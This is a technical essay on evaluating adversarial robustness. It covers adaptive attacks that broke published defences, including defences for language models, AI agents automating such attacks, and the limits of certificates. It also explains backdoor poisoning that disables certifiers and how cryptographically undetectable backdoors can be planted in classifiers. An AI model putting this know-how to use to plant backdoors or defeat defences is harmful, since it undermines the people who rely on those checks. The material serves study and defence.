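$$\min_\theta \varphi(\theta, A_0)\;\le\;\max_A\min_\theta\varphi(\theta, A)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_A\varphi(\theta, A)$$

A learner who fits the old attacks as well as possible gets the payoff on the left. An attacker who studies the released model before choosing an attack can get at least the payoff on the right.

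*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the defence is completely specified. The attacker may use everything known about the defence and must respect only the stated limits. If the defender then changes the defence, the evaluation has to start again.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference that claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model, but offered no certificates. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and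 reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

The original evaluation already contained a warning sign, because images prepared on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, which was lower than the attack with full access achieved. An attacker without access to the model should never do better than one with full access. Other warning signs are a single-step attack beating a multi-step one, or random sampling finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.

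Adaptive evaluation soon became common, but it was often done badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all 13 defences it selected, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Defenders often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) likewise bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

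AI agents can now automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could do. In early 2025, agents working alone broke between 13% and 21% of the published image-classifier defences that Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected in *AutoAdvExBench*. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposed automated research of this kind as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

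Even an adaptive test restricts what the attacker can do. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, so a defence that passes has withstood ten rounds of search. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on the attacker's computation, since a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

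An attack may also fail because it is weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, reports that no attack succeeded on two benchmarks. On a third, an automated attack did little better than the benchmark's original attacks, so the paper left it out of its stress tests. The paper acknowledges that a broader evaluation would need other attacks.

### What a tester can claim from failed attempts

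Suppose a tester draws *n* attacks independently from a fixed source, such as prompts sampled from one attacking model, and all of them fail. If each attack had a chance *p* of success, they would all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every *p* for which this probability is below 5%, which leaves

$$p\;\le\;1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 failures, the bound on *p* is 0.3%. One success among the 1,000 attempts would raise it to 0.47%. If *p* is 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

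The bound also applies only to attacks from the same source. It limits the average payoff over that source, while an attacker who searches is looking for the maximum, which can be much higher. For example, suppose a classifier's margin is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, plus a constant. Every weight is 1 or −1, the attacker may change each value by up to ε, and the margin on the unaltered image is 320ε.

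The shift in this margin from a uniformly random change has a standard deviation of 32ε. The classifier therefore fails only when the shift is at least ten standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens less than once in 10²¹ tries. A tester who draws 100,000 random changes will almost certainly see no failures and can correctly conclude that at most 0.003% of the permitted changes fool the classifier. But an attacker who moves every value against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by 3,072ε, more than nine times the amount needed to fool the classifier.

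Sampling is more useful with certificates than with failed attacks, because each certificate covers every change the attacker is allowed to make to an image. Suppose a verifier certifies 65% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, the certified share of all such images is at least 63.8% with 95% confidence. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that accuracy can't fall below this share under any attacker limited to the allowed changes, provided that none of those changes alters an image's true class. The calculation also requires test images that the developers didn't use to choose their settings.

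### Can an attacked input have a certificate?

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make models secure. Its central argument is that a certificate computed after deployment does not show that the model's answer is correct. Researchers usually compute certificates around unaltered test images whose class they know. A deployed system receives an unlabelled image that an attacker may already have altered. A certificate around this image proves that nearby images get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong.

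If a classifier ignores its input and always returns the same class with an estimated probability of 0.75, randomised smoothing with σ = 0.25 would give every image a certified radius of about 0.17.

Mangal and colleagues had already proved a result that answers part of this argument. It uses the same symmetry as Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack. If an attacker moves an image by at most ε and the system certifies the altered image out to ε, the attack has not changed the system's answer. The constant classifier is also easy to detect before deployment, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it would score 10%.

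Both sides, including Cullen and colleagues, accept that the answer cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified distance. They disagree on whether a user can count on the attacker to stay within it. An attacker who goes further can move an image deep into the region of another class, where the wrong answer gets its own certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated such "spoofed" certificates using large changes.

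### When the perturbation set is wrong

Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker may measure distance differently from the verifier. If an attacker can change each of *d* input values by up to a fixed limit, a certificate for a Euclidean radius *r* covers every such attack only if that limit is at most *r*/√*d*. For a photograph with 224 by 224 pixels and three colours, *d* is 150,528, so a radius of 1 covers changes of up to about 0.66/255 per value, which is less than one step of an 8-bit colour value. Rotations may fall outside both kinds of limit.

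They recommend designing certificates for the attacks that a system is likely to face, and covering several kinds of attack at once. Mangal and colleagues reply that methods for simple distances can often be adapted. For rotations, for example, the verifier can limit the angle instead of the pixel values. They also treat resistance to tiny changes as a minimum requirement, since an attacker with more options can still make tiny changes. This is a good reason to want such certificates, but a system that resists tiny changes may still be insecure.

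A perturbation set can also be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested an MNIST model with 87% certified accuracy for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Changes of this size can turn one digit into another. The team altered images within the limit and asked people to label the results. The model agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand.

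The certificates were mathematically correct, but they guaranteed, for example, that the model would keep answering "3" even when the image had become a 5. The problem is the payoff, which compares the model's answer with the original class *y* after every permitted change. Mangal and colleagues' theorem does not apply either, because its assumption about true classes does not hold here.

The problem arises only when the limit on changes is large. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had achieved robustness to changes that large. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the changes are usually too faint to turn a cat into a dog. But no simple distance will always match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of different classes is as hard as solving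 the classification task.

### Publishing certificates and trusting them

Certificates can help an attacker by ruling out changes that are too small to succeed. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, found that an attacker who uses a model's certificates can often find smaller successful changes than standard attacks do. The certificates remain valid, because these changes lie outside the certified radius, but smaller changes are harder to detect. *Et Tu Certifications* advises releasing only the predicted class, since an attacker can reconstruct a smoothed classifier's certificate from its class probabilities and noise level.

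The harm from disclosing certificates, like the harm from disclosing a defence, depends on what the attacker already knows. If the model's parameters are public, attackers can run the verifier and compute the certificates themselves.

The position paper's final concern is that users who hear "guaranteed" may neglect other protections, so that certificates provide "more security theater than actual security". Cullen and colleagues accept in principle that partial protection is better than none, but think that false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They offer no measurements of how users respond to certificates. They cite studies of differential privacy, a method for limiting what published data reveal about individuals, and call for similar work on certificates. The warning is reasonable, but it concerns how people describe and use certificates, and clearly stating the perturbation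 set would address much of it.

### Inputs without a certificate

Certified accuracy on a test set describes a deployed system only if the inputs it receives resemble the test images. A system can avoid this assumption by computing a certificate for each input as it arrives. It then needs a fallback for inputs it can't certify, such as a slower program or a human reviewer.

An attacker can target the fallback a system uses when certification fails. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) planted *backdoors*, hidden behaviours activated by a particular input pattern called the *trigger*. They designed the backdoors to make certification fail, whether or not the model's answer was correct. Adding 1% malicious examples to the training data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points.

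Suppose a service receives 10,000 images a day, certifies 90% of them and sends the other 1,000 to reviewers. If an attacker submits 5,000 more images with the trigger and the service can certify only 5% of these, the reviewers' workload rises to 5,750 images. The attacker has then disrupted the service without making any certificate false.

### An attacker who moves before the learner

In this attack, the attacker *poisons* the data before training and adds the trigger after deployment. The attacker has therefore partly chosen the learner's parameters. A certificate for the finished model is still valid for the input it covers. But the tester's images don't contain the trigger, so certified accuracy on them may be high even though the model has a backdoor. Lorenz and colleagues tried adapting existing backdoor defences and found that they had little or no effect.

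The attacker can also be the party that trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company may hold a secret key for changing a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The paper proves that the company can hide such a backdoor in two ways.

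The *signature backdoor* works with any classifier. In a digital signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. To find any input on which it differs from the original classifier, a tester would have to forge a signature. If a random string were valid with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, the tester would need to try about 10⁷⁷ random inputs to expect one valid signature.

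The *random-feature backdoor* is hidden even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random weights from a source with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers and complexity theorists believe are hard. The proof does not cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

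Anyone with the key to either backdoor can find an adversarial example for every input. The researchers conclude that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness.

A sound verifier can't certify any input of a backdoored model for a radius that includes the backdoor's change. No efficient verifier can therefore certify the honest version of a random-feature network at that radius either, except with negligible probability. If one could, a tester could detect the backdoor by running the verifier on both models and seeing which received certificates. This limit does not apply to a verifier that may take exponential time, as branch and bound can.

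The bank's possible checks therefore differ in what they can achieve:

| What the bank does | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Tests accuracy on new applications | Misses both kinds |
| Attacks the model using queries alone | Misses both kinds |
| Runs an efficient analysis of the weights | Misses the random-feature kind |
| Demands proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm | Misses the random-feature kind if the company chose the random numbers |
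| Trains the model a little further | Can leave the signature kind intact |
| Averages the answers over noisy copies of each input | Disables either kind if its changes are much smaller than the noise |

The bank can strengthen the proof of training by supplying the random numbers itself or generating them jointly with several parties. This helps if the bank is buying only computing power, but not if it also relies on the company's expertise to design the training. Further training can fail because a company can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it.

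Averaging over noise, a form of randomised smoothing, works without detecting the backdoor, but the bank must know roughly how large the backdoor's changes are. A company that knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. If the bank then adds more noise, the classifier becomes less accurate on honest applications.
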